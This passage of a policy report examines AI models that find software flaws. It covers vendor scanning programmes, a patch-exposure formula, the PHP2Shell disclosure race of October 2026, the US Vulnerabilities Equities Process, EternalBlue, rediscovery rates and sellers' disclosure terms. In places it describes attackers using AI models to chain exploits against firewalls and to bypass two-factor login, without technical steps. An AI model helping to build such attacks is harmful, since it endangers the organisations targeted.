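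### What the vetted programmes found and fixed

The Glasswing partners, who were given vetted access, have found 10,000 or more serious flaws. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare said the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

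Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself:

| Anthropic's open-source scan, June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects scanned | More than 1,000 |
| Possible flaws | 23,019 |
| Estimated to be high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical findings independently reviewed | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | Over 90% of those reviewed, or roughly 1,600 |

The confirmation rate is impressive, because maintainers complain most about false reports. But within about eight weeks of the programme's launch, reviewers had checked little more than a quarter of the serious findings. At that pace, checking the other 4,450 would have taken until late October, about two months after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights.

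CyberScoop does not report how many of the open-source flaws had been patched. The Atlantic Council found that details had been published for 27 of 1,611 listed flaws in the same period. This suggests that few had been fixed, since details usually stay secret until a fix is out. Some of the published flaws are in important software. AhnLab's *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* lists the web server NGINX, the encryption library wolfSSL and the image processor ImageMagick among the affected products.

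Fixes come faster where one organisation both owns the code and pays people to maintain it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, started in March. By late June, people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and the system had automatically counted more than 500,000. These totals don't measure how serious the flaws were, and the automatic count is weaker evidence than a developer's judgement.

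Claude Security was running at the time on Opus 4.8, a model sold to the public. OpenAI likewise told most defenders to start with GPT-5.5, its general model, rather than its cyber version. Much repair work evidently doesn't need the most restricted models.

OpenAI designed its open-source programme, Patch the Planet, around the shortage of maintainers. It pays security researchers to check findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before anything reaches a project. More than 30 projects had signed up by June. The first five-day sprint found hundreds of issues to review, and maintainers accepted dozens of patches. That is far fewer than Anthropic's 23,019 candidates, but each patch had completed the steps where most findings are held up. Anthropic also reports $4 million in direct donations to open-source security groups, which, unlike its model credits, can be used to pay maintainers.

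### How long a system stays exposed

A simple formula shows who loses the race after a patch comes out. Let P be the number of days before an organisation installs the patch, and E the number of days before attackers have a working exploit, both counted from the patch's release:

exposure = max(0, P − E)

If the organisation is faster than the attackers, its exposure is zero. The figures below are invented:

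| Organisation | P | Exposure if E = 30 | If E = 5 | If E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 1 day | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Regional insurer | 14 days | 0 days | 9 days | 13 days |
| Rural hospital | 60 days | 30 days | 55 days | 59 days |

A cloud provider with engineers on call and automatic tests can still patch its systems before faster attackers exploit a flaw. A hospital has one technician, and the makers of its medical equipment have to approve updates, so it was already patching too slowly when attackers needed a month to develop an exploit. Faster attacks make the most difference to an insurer that routinely takes two weeks to patch, because that used to be fast enough.

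E can also be negative, if attackers have an exploit before the patch is released. With E = −4, even the cloud provider is exposed for five days. But a software maker can send the patch to big hosts before the public release, so their P can be negative too. If the cloud provider installs it three days before the release, its exposure falls to one day. The hospital doesn't get the patch early, so it is exposed for 64 days.

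Measured patching times are closer to the hospital's than to the cloud provider's. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 54% of the flaws it studied in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of company networks during the year, and took a median of 32 days. The security firm VulnCheck found that attacks on about a third of the exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2025 began on or before the day the flaw became public. With P = 32 and E = 0, a typical device that somebody fixed was exposed for about a month.

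The formula also shows how finding more flaws can hurt an organisation that is slow to patch. Suppose attackers have a 0.01% chance each day of finding a certain flaw on their own and using it on the hospital. Over five years, the risk is about 17%. If a defender finds the flaw first and a patch comes out, attackers learn of the flaw, and the daily chance rises to 0.5% for the hospital's 55 exposed days. The risk is then about 24%, so the hospital would have been safer if the defender had not found the flaw.

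If attackers also have good models, and their daily chance of finding the flaw on their own triples to 0.03%, leaving the flaw in place carries a 42% risk over five years. The patch is then the better choice even for the hospital. The cloud provider gains in either case because it has no exposed days. These numbers are also invented, but in general, the better attackers are at finding flaws themselves, the stronger the case for finding and publishing those flaws first.

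### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 this race took place in public over PHP, a programming language that web servers use to build pages for roughly 70% of websites. PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request may use, and stops a request that goes over. One flaw could corrupt PHP's memory when that happened, and a related one could make PHP use stale data. An attacker who exploited the two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could run programs on the server without logging in.

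People had known about parts of the problem for years. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that reported the flaws, traces this kind of attack back to 2004. In 2020 somebody reported that very long variables could exhaust PHP's memory, but little came of it. An outside audit in 2024 found the same fault but did not show that it was exploitable.

The nonprofit PHP Foundation has since explained why it didn't act then. Every possible fix risked breaking existing programs or creating new problems, and the security team feared choosing the wrong one. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the foundation's account that work stalled and restarted for months, partly because nobody knew how to use the fault to take over a system.

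Calif started its audit on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, which gave it OpenAI's restricted models. Calif didn't expect much, because others had already searched PHP with AI. Within days it found a way to take over WordPress sites, and it kept looking until it found more reliable ones. Calif credits "asking the right questions" about the 2004 research, so human experience directed at least part of the search. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

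Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, and they became the Foundation's top priority. A working exploit had settled a two-year debate, which supports giving some defenders the ability to write exploits as well as find bugs.

The fix took much longer than the discovery. The Foundation needed 71 days to develop it, test it and pass it privately to large hosting companies and software distributors. The secret almost lasted until the release, set for 21 October:

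- 17 October: an attacker using an anonymising network tried the exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers. Amazon's statement, quoted in Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, says it isn't clear how the attacker knew.
- About 19 October: rumours spread on social media. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work, and copies circulated after it deleted the original.
- 20 October: the Foundation published a warning a day early, though the fix was not ready to ship. That evening a suspicious request reached the decoys of the security firm OffSeq, about 16 hours before the patch.
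- 21 October: early in the day the software distributor Chainguard published files containing the fix, according to the Foundation. Anyone could now study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard didn't respond to the allegation. The official patches came out at 14:00 UTC.

Hundreds of websites went offline that Wednesday as a precaution. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began soon after the release. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counted nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, one of which sent 269 requests, but its decoys could not show whether any of these attempts would have led to a break-in.

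Few attacks were confirmed to have succeeded. Attackers ran code on another researcher's decoy, and the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October.

The most serious known campaign targeted firewalls that had PHP built in. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes it using files recovered by the security company Dream. The attackers used a search engine for internet devices to find about 19,000 firewalls, then narrowed these to 240 by country and software version. They broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. They only left a hidden way back into 22 of them, and concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

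PHP2Shell alone did not give the attackers full control of a firewall, so they added a Linux exploit that did. GPT-6 Cyber has written hundreds of exploits of this kind, but the attackers apparently used less restricted tools. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports that they had installed Claude Code, and Greig adds that they used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Neither account shows how much of the exploit AI wrote.

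Dream counts 25 servers in its own report. The company sells security products and used one of them for this research. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on Dream's findings. If the findings are right, the attackers took passwords and a full list of the organisation's users, and probably still had access in late October.

In the formula, E was two or three days for those firewalls. The US government gave its agencies until 29 October to install the PHP patch, so an agency that used all eight days could have been exposed for five or six of them. A firewall's owner may have to wait longer, because the maker first has to include the new PHP in its own update.

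### Why the damage stayed small

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged that the disclosure process broke down "at the moment of truth". A week later Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded that the embargo had largely held. Both have a point, because the last two days went badly, but by then the biggest hosts had the fix or were about to get it. DreamHost, for example, announced that it had updated its whole network.

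Defenders were also lucky that the attack is harder on a busy website than on a quiet test machine. It depends on reaching the right spot in the server's memory, and every other visitor's request interferes with that. Wiz knew of no public exploit that worked on every server, though partners had privately shown it some that worked on a variety of targets. An attacker therefore had to adapt the exploit to each kind of target, as the firewall group did.

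By December the trade press was asking whether the industry had overreacted to "Black October" (Irei 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The low damage doesn't settle whether it had, because nobody knows how much of that was due to early patches, to sites going offline or to the difficulty of the exploit. An equally widespread flaw that was easier to exploit might have done much more damage.

The problem also isn't over. Google's VirusTotal service identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions so old that the project no longer updates them. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. In November another flaw turned up, and everyone who had patched in October had to patch again. An attacker could again run code if something interrupted PHP while it was overwriting a visitor's session data (Arghire, 2026,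 *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

OpenAI said frontier AI had found PHP2Shell before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The dates support this, since the first known attack came more than two months after Calif's report. But three other teams found the same flaws with AI that year, so a capable attacker might well have found them too. The 71 days between report and patch left users exposed to that risk.

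### Theories of offence and defence

Scholars of conflict have long asked whether a technology favours attack or defence, meaning which side has to spend more to achieve its goals. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argued that this question has no single answer for cyberspace as a whole, because the cost of an attack or defence depends on the skills of the organisations involved and how well they manage complicated technology. Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. Slayton argued that attackers often succeed because the defence is badly managed and the attackers have simpler goals.

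The PHP2Shell flaw kept a cloud host very busy for one week and may have given a foreign group lasting access to a government-affiliated network.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. Many have survived because they weren't worth an attacker's time. A skilled criminal who can attack only a few targets a month will choose a bank over a rural hospital. If AI makes attacks easy enough, the criminal can attack both. The hospital's risk could then rise sharply even if its exposure only went from 55 days to 59, because many more attackers would try to break in during that time.

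Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that AI had helped defenders on balance until then. Withers gives three reasons why this might change:

- Running costs: the best models may be too expensive for defenders to use on everything they own, while an attacker only pays to try one weak spot.
- Full automation: AI that carries out whole attacks would work at a speed and scale that human teams can't match.
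- Reliability: attackers who don't mind collateral damage can put up with an AI system's mistakes, and defenders can't.

The worry about running costs has held up least well. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over a test network for $168, which attackers can afford, but so can any firm that wants to test itself. Defenders can also share costs, because one good search of PHP for flaws protects everyone who installs the fix, while an attacker still has to adapt the exploit to each kind of target. The shortage is now of people who can check and fix the flaws.

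Automation has advanced since Withers wrote, but Woodward and Rogoyski note two limits. The AI-run campaigns seen by August 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This only helps organisations that have someone monitoring their alarms.

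The events of 2024 to 2026 support the point about reliability most strongly. The PHP team delayed its fix because it feared breaking other people's websites. The firewall attackers crashed one of their two main targets, which never came back online, and kept working on the other.

### The long run and the transition

Anthropic hopes its work will bring "a permanent advantage for defenders". The usual argument is that attackers gain at first, because existing software is full of old flaws, and defenders gain later, because they can search their code before anyone else sees it. A program has a limited number of flaws, and each one needs fixing only once. Glasswing partners already use Mythos to check new code before release, and Anthropic suggests rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

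If well-tested software were running out of flaws, searches should start to find none. The evidence is mixed. Mythos found only one minor problem in curl, but GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox even after Mozilla had fixed the 271 found in its tests with Mythos. PHP had been through several AI audits before Calif's.

But each of these searches used a newer model or better questions, so we can't tell from them whether the software is getting safer. A fairer test would be to run last year's model on this year's version and count the flaws it finds. That would resemble an attack by someone using an open-weight model a few months behind the best. New code also adds flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about programs that people with little expertise now create with AI and bring into their companies.

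The claim about the transition has better support. Attackers were using PHP2Shell on firewalls within three days of the patch, and most organisations take weeks to install patches. The length of the transition will vary between organisations. For a browser that updates itself, it could end when models stop finding serious flaws before release, but for a server running unmaintained software, it ends only when somebody replaces the server.

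Defenders gain more than attackers where one team can fix the code and deliver the fix quickly. This applies to cloud providers, makers of browsers and phones, and the millions of people and small firms that depend on them. It also applies to the dental clinics if their supplier hosts the booking program.

Organisations that run their own ageing equipment are worse off, at least for some years. Attackers can learn from each new patch how to break into systems that lack it, and AI makes these organisations worth attacking. Volunteer maintainers lose time even when their software improves. The PHP Foundation says bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, according to Whittaker. Selling either group a better tool for finding flaws would do little to help. A hospital, for example, needs somebody to install its updates or move its systems to a host that will,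 and the maintainers need paid help.

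## Who must be told when a model finds a flaw

Calif reported the PHP flaws to the people who could fix them, because it did the audit to get flaws repaired. Another finder could have kept quiet, since no general American law requires someone who discovers a flaw to tell the software's maker. A bank could have protected its own servers and said nothing, and a spy agency could have saved the flaws for breaking into foreign networks. Companies that sell flaw-finding models let many more people choose whether to report what they find.

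### How the US government decides

The NSA has had to decide for decades whether to report the flaws it finds, because it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it reports a flaw, everyone who installs the patch is safer, but the NSA loses a way into foreign systems. Since the Obama administration, the government has weighed these interests, which officials call equities, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The first Trump administration published the VEP's rules in November 2017, after the government had lost control of hacking tools that others then used in large attacks, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

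The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default. Agencies may keep a flaw secret only if they have a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Ten bodies sit on the board that decides: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense (which includes the NSA), Justice (which includes the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. A White House official directs the process, and the NSA acts as its secretariat.

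Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a web server that both American hospitals and foreign ministries use. The process runs as follows:

1. Submission: the NSA describes the flaw and the affected products, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. Notice: within one business day, the secretariat alerts the other members.
3. Objections: a member with a stake in the matter has five business days to agree or object. If members disagree, they meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
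4. Decision: if they find none, the board seeks a consensus and otherwise takes a majority vote. A member that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. Follow-up: if the board votes to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw, it reviews that decision every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely other people are to find the flaw, and whether owners would install a patch. It weighs these dangers against the flaw's value for spying or police work, and asks whether another method would work as well. It also considers relations with companies and allies. The board can compromise, for example by telling owners how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

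Some flaws are exempt from this review. A company that sells an exploit to an agency can insist on a non-disclosure agreement, which may prevent the agency from telling the software's maker about the flaw. Brokers have good reason to ask for such agreements because they want their exploits to stay secret. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can also prevent disclosure. The agency must report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has, but the detailed rules are classified.

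The VEP is also only a policy, so a president can change it. Members of Congress proposed writing it into law in 2017, but their bill did not pass.

### What the published numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It had kept some of the others secret, and makers had fixed the rest before the NSA told them. The figure doesn't show how long the NSA waited before disclosing. An agency could use a flaw for three years, report it when it was no longer useful, and still count it as disclosed.

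Congress later required an annual count. The first public one, released in early 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of them had been through the process in an earlier year, so the annual reviews sometimes change a decision.

That count doesn't include the flaws the government kept, so nobody can work out what share it disclosed. A minor bug in an obscure program also adds as much to the count as a way into every Windows computer. Any disclosure rate based on the board's decisions would leave out exempt flaws, which may be among the most useful to an attacker, since somebody thought them worth buying.

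### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It let an attacker run programs on a computer without a password by sending it specially made messages. According to former officials quoted by The Washington Post, the NSA used the exploit for more than five years and collected remarkable intelligence with it. Some of those officials had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

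In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. One month later the group published the EternalBlue exploit. On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, a program that used the exploit to spread between computers and locked each victim's files. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June the NotPetya attack used the same exploit against companies in Ukraine and far beyond. War on the Rocks puts the damage from the leaked tools at $10 billion.

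The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to release a patch before the leak, but it came too late for hospitals that updated slowly. If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, many of the computers that WannaCry hit would have had the fix for years. The NSA would also have lost five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders can't measure.

The thieves took a finished exploit, so nobody had to rediscover the flaw to cause this damage. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret therefore has to consider both the risk that somebody else will find it and the risk that somebody will steal it.

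### The chance that somebody else finds it

Keeping a flaw secret would endanger only the targets if nobody else would ever find it and no one could steal it, but secrecy leaves everybody exposed if criminals are about to find it. Researchers call a second discovery of the same flaw "rediscovery", and two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often it happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND Corporation, examined 207 exploits from a private group whose customers included governments. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws became public between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in a typical year and 0.87% over 90 days. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

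Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. If two people separately reported the same flaw to its maker, that was a rediscovery. Their first version covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15 to 20% within a year, as Naked Security reported. But some of the "duplicates" in Chrome's records came from Google's own automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same thing twice. The authors removed these and published a revision in October 2017:

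| Software | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The revision also dropped an estimate from the original abstract, which is still on Herr and colleagues' publication page. That abstract suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government had kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The revised paper says the public knows too little about the government's collection to support a strong claim of that kind.

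The studies disagree partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's flaws came from specialists who chose them for their usefulness in an attack, and most were in closed-source software such as Windows. Many of the flaws that Herr and colleagues studied were in open-source browsers, where large numbers of researchers look for flaws to earn rewards. RAND also asked whether the public would find flaws that a skilled private team already had, while Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties found independently.

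Neither figure is a true yearly risk. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it came before the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. A longer window would have caught more. Both studies also miss anyone who found a flaw and used it without reporting it, which is the case that matters most to a potential victim.

To see how the risk builds up, let r be the chance that somebody else finds a flaw in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − r, and the chance that nobody does for t years in a row is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times. So:

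chance of rediscovery within t years = 1 − (1 − r)^t

| Yearly rate, r | Basis | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 11% | 25% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 24% | 49% |
| 20% | Top of their original range | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | Invented | 75% | 97% |

The first row may be too low, judging by RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long exploits survive, using the 127 for which they had a discovery date and a clear outcome. Half were publicly known within 5.07 years, about twice the share the formula gives. A constant yearly rate of about 13% would produce that result, which is close to the revised figure from the other study.

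The gap arises partly because RAND's 5.76% is the median of yearly figures that varied widely, and those figures came from a larger set that included exploits of uncertain status. The match with the other study may be a coincidence, since the two measured different things. 5.7% is a poor guide to the risk of keeping a flaw for several years.

The rate isn't constant either. A quarter of RAND's exploits were publicly known within 18 months, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Easy flaws are found first, so a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is probably harder to find than a new one. Ablon and Bogart found nothing about the type of flaw or software that reliably predicted which exploits would last.

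If r is 5.7%, adding a 3% chance each year that somebody steals the exploit raises the chance of losing control of it within five years from 25% to 36%. The 3% is invented, but the losses of EternalBlue and of Trenchant's tools show that the risk of theft isn't zero.

### What happens when everyone has the same model

Before AI, two teams often found different flaws because they searched in different places with different skills. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if researchers used the same techniques. Customers who buy the same model use the same techniques, so they could find the same flaws.

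Suppose one scan of a program has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. If ten other customers each scan the program once, the chance that at least one finds it is 18%. If 100 do, it is 87%. These figures treat the scans as independent, which they aren't quite, because the model will find some flaws in almost every scan and others in none, however often people try. So r should rise steeply for flaws that a model on sale can find, and much less for the rest.

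The number of people searching for flaws is growing too. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. Otto needed six hours. The Next Web reports that a criminal used a leading model to find a way around two-factor login, wrote an exploit, and used it before any defender knew about the flaw.

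PHP2Shell is the clearest case of duplicate discovery in 2026, since four teams found the same flaws with AI. An agency that had been keeping those flaws secret would have lost that secrecy that year. But one famous case can't show how often duplicate discovery happens, and all four teams were searching software widely known to be important.

Other evidence is less direct. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, using figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). More discoveries should mean that others find more of the flaws that governments hold, but the doubling doesn't show how many people found each flaw.

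It is reasonable to argue that r will stay low, because software may contain so many flaws that two searchers keep finding different ones. The successive searches of Firefox aren't evidence for this, because GPT-6 Cyber couldn't have found the flaws that Mozilla had already found with Mythos and fixed.

AI companies could use a simple test to measure how often they find the same flaws. Two companies would search the same version of a program without sharing results. If one found 100 flaws, the other found 80, and 20 were on both lists, the first company would have found a quarter of the second's flaws. Repeating the test with several models and programs would show which flaws are likely to stay secret. OpenAI's Patch the Planet removes duplicate findings before it contacts maintainers, so its records might provide a first estimate of the overlap.

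A higher r makes a flaw that a government keeps secret more dangerous to the public. It also makes the flaw less useful to the government, because somebody will probably report it soon. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the NSA kept dozens of zero-days. If it had 50, others would find about three a year at RAND's rate and 25 a year at a rate of 50%.

Trey Herr drew the same conclusion from the higher 2017 figures, telling CyberScoop that the government should keep fewer flaws or more strictly examine its reasons for keeping them. *After the Flood*, by Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), argues that the VEP must change because AI is expected to find many more flaws. Daniel helped run the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

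### What the sellers require

The VEP binds agencies, not AI companies. Anthropic follows its own policy for flaws it finds. According to SecPod, it tells the maintainers first, after a person has reviewed the finding, and makes exceptions if attackers are already using the flaw or nobody responds. The maintainers have 90 days from the report, with a possible 45-day extension, before Anthropic publishes, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026). PHP's developers needed 71 days, so they would have met the 90-day deadline. OpenAI's 2025 policy set no fixed deadline, which is easier on volunteers but lets a slow company leave its customers exposed for longer.

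ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private version of the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). One of its two guests, Ben Buchanan, advises Anthropic. The comparison is useful, but Anthropic has no board of outside members with competing interests. The think tank CEPA says that private control of such a model makes it much harder to agree on who should decide about disclosure. For example, if Anthropic found a flaw in a rival's product, it would decide for itself when to report the flaw.

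Customers have more freedom to decide whom to tell. Suppose the company behind the dental booking program uses Mythos to check an open-source library the program depends on, and the model finds a serious flaw. The company can repair its own copy in an afternoon, but thousands of other products still contain the flaw, and their makers will learn of it only if the company tells the library's maintainers.

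The sellers' conditions for approval don't require customers to report the flaws they find, and Anthropic let Glasswing partners choose whether to share what they found. A customer can therefore build up a private collection of flaws in other people's software just by not reporting them.

Selling the flaws would be riskier for the customer, because a bank that Anthropic approved to test its own systems would not be allowed to sell an exploit to a broker. But that risk depends on Anthropic noticing the sale. A finding looks the same in the records whether the customer plans to fix the flaw or sell it, and a broker who wants exclusive rights will pay the customer to stay silent.

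A duty to report could close much of this gap. Customers who found a serious flaw in someone else's product would have to tell the maker within, say, a week. They could send the AI company proof of the report without the flaw's details, which would address banks' worry about giving the company a list of weaknesses. Flaws in a customer's own software would need a different rule, because the maker would already know about them and the public would mainly need a patch.

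Testing firms would object that their clients often own the results and forbid the firms to disclose them. The AI company could require firms to change those contracts before it approves them as customers. A dishonest customer would still ignore the rule, but the company might see from the records that the customer had found a flaw and never sent a receipt, which would give it a reason to investigate.

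Some governments have made reporting compulsory for product makers. Since 2021 China has required them to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. This can help the state coordinate repairs, but it also gives officials early knowledge of flaws that they could use for spying. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is set to require makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw in their product. Neither rule requires an ordinary customer to tell a foreign software maker about a flaw that a model has found.

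In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, its voluntary clearinghouse for flaws (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had promised too much, though the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. An AI company could also learn from it that two of its customers had found the same flaw. But companies would have a good reason not to take part if officials were free to pass unpatched flaws to the NSA's hackers.

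### When the customer is an intelligence agency

*Move Along, Nothing to See Here*, by exploringchatgpt, cites an anonymous US official who told the Associated Press that American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos with Anthropic under Project Glasswing. The official said the model identified flaws within hours. Senator Mark Warner had described it as breaking into systems, but the official said that finding the flaws didn't mean it had exploited them in that time. The model was examining sensitive government systems, so the work was defensive.

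The NSA could use the same model to search software that a foreign ministry uses. It would normally have to submit any unknown flaw it found to the VEP, which applies whenever the government learns of such a flaw, whatever tool it used. A commercial customer can keep a flaw without asking anyone, so the NSA faces a stricter rule in this respect.

That protection would weaken if the agency bought the finding from a contractor. The contractor could run the model, write the exploit, and sell it under an agreement that forbids disclosure. To prevent this, an AI company could bar customers from using its models to develop exploits sold on such terms. It could also ask agencies to put every flaw found with its models through the full process. Officials would probably refuse to prove that they had done so, but a contractual promise would at least give inspectors and congressional committees something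 to check.

Monitoring would also be harder. A spy agency won't want an AI company to see which foreign systems interest it, and may insist on running the model on a classified network. The company would then lose the records it uses to catch misuse and have to rely on the agency's own inspectors, as a supplier of conventional weapons does.

The NSA has a conflict of interest when it tests AI models, and it has the same conflict in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), because its own hackers may want to keep secret some of the flaws being reviewed. The other nine bodies on the VEP board provide some protection because they also vote, but they have no similar vote on the NSA's tests of AI models.

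Britain has published an equities process that also defaults to disclosure, but many governments have published nothing. An AI company could make publishing such a process a condition of selling exploit-writing models to a foreign intelligence service. This would exclude some American allies, and they might turn to open-weight models that come with no conditions.

### The case for keeping some flaws

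Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, argued that governments need to use some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). A foreign spy service or terrorist group won't comply with a subpoena, and a hidden flaw in its software may be the only way to learn its plans. Reporting the flaw could also reveal past operations, because the target might search its systems for signs that someone had used the flaw.

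Defenders of secrecy add that disclosure may achieve little. Ablon and Bogart explain that if a program contains many flaws, repairing one leaves an attacker plenty of others. If flaws are very hard to find, nobody else is likely to find the one the government holds. In both cases, the public gains little from the repair while the government loses a source of intelligence. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that, by this reasoning, a board acting in good faith would hardly ever vote to disclose a flaw held by the NSA if rediscovery were rare enough. It also cites two critics of the process, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who doubt that such a board can judge these technical questions at all.

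Models weaken the argument from rarity, since a flaw that was hard for people to find may be easy for a model that thousands of customers can use. They also reduce what an agency loses by disclosing a flaw, if they can find a replacement and write the exploit within hours. The exploit writers RAND studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

The argument that one repair hardly matters is weaker too. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studied Chrome's open-source base and Firefox, found that discovering and patching flaws clearly made it harder for attackers to find new ones. If flaws became scarcer as a result, an agency could argue, perhaps correctly, that the ones it still held had become more valuable. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) expects a dangerous period, with many attackers using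 newly found flaws, before software becomes more secure. The public would gain most from early reports during that period.

Intelligence agencies still have a strong case for keeping some flaws secret. If only a foreign army uses a program, and no available model can find the flaw in it, secrecy puts few other people at risk. The case is much weaker for a flaw in Windows or PHP that a model on sale can find in an afternoon.

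Before voting to keep a flaw, the VEP board could make this distinction by having analysts run the leading models on the affected software, without telling the models where to look. If a model found the flaw, the board would normally disclose it. The analysts would repeat the test whenever a stronger model came out, since open-weight models catch up within months and a yearly review would be too slow. They could run open-weight models on the government's own machines, so that no AI company would learn which software the government was examining. To test the best closed models this way, the government would need the companies to install them on its machines.

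## Whether export controls can cover exploit tools and AI models

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it gives foreigners certain goods, software or technical knowledge. In June 2026 the US government applied them to two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both off worldwide. Governments had already spent years trying to apply such laws to hacking tools. Their first attempts threatened people who report security flaws as well as companies that sell spyware, and the United States didn't adopt a version that separates the two until 2021. The order against Anthropic revived that problem and added another, because lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

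### The 2013 definition

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no legal force of its own. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule*, its members, 41 states at the time, agree on lists of items and then write the lists into their own laws. In December 2013 they added tools connected with "intrusion software". The term covers programs designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. Such a program must also either take or change data, as Hacking Team's spyware did, or change how another program runs so that the device carries out an outsider's instructions, as many exploits do.

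The members did not put intrusion software itself on the list, so a traveller with an infected phone isn't an exporter. They controlled what surrounds it:

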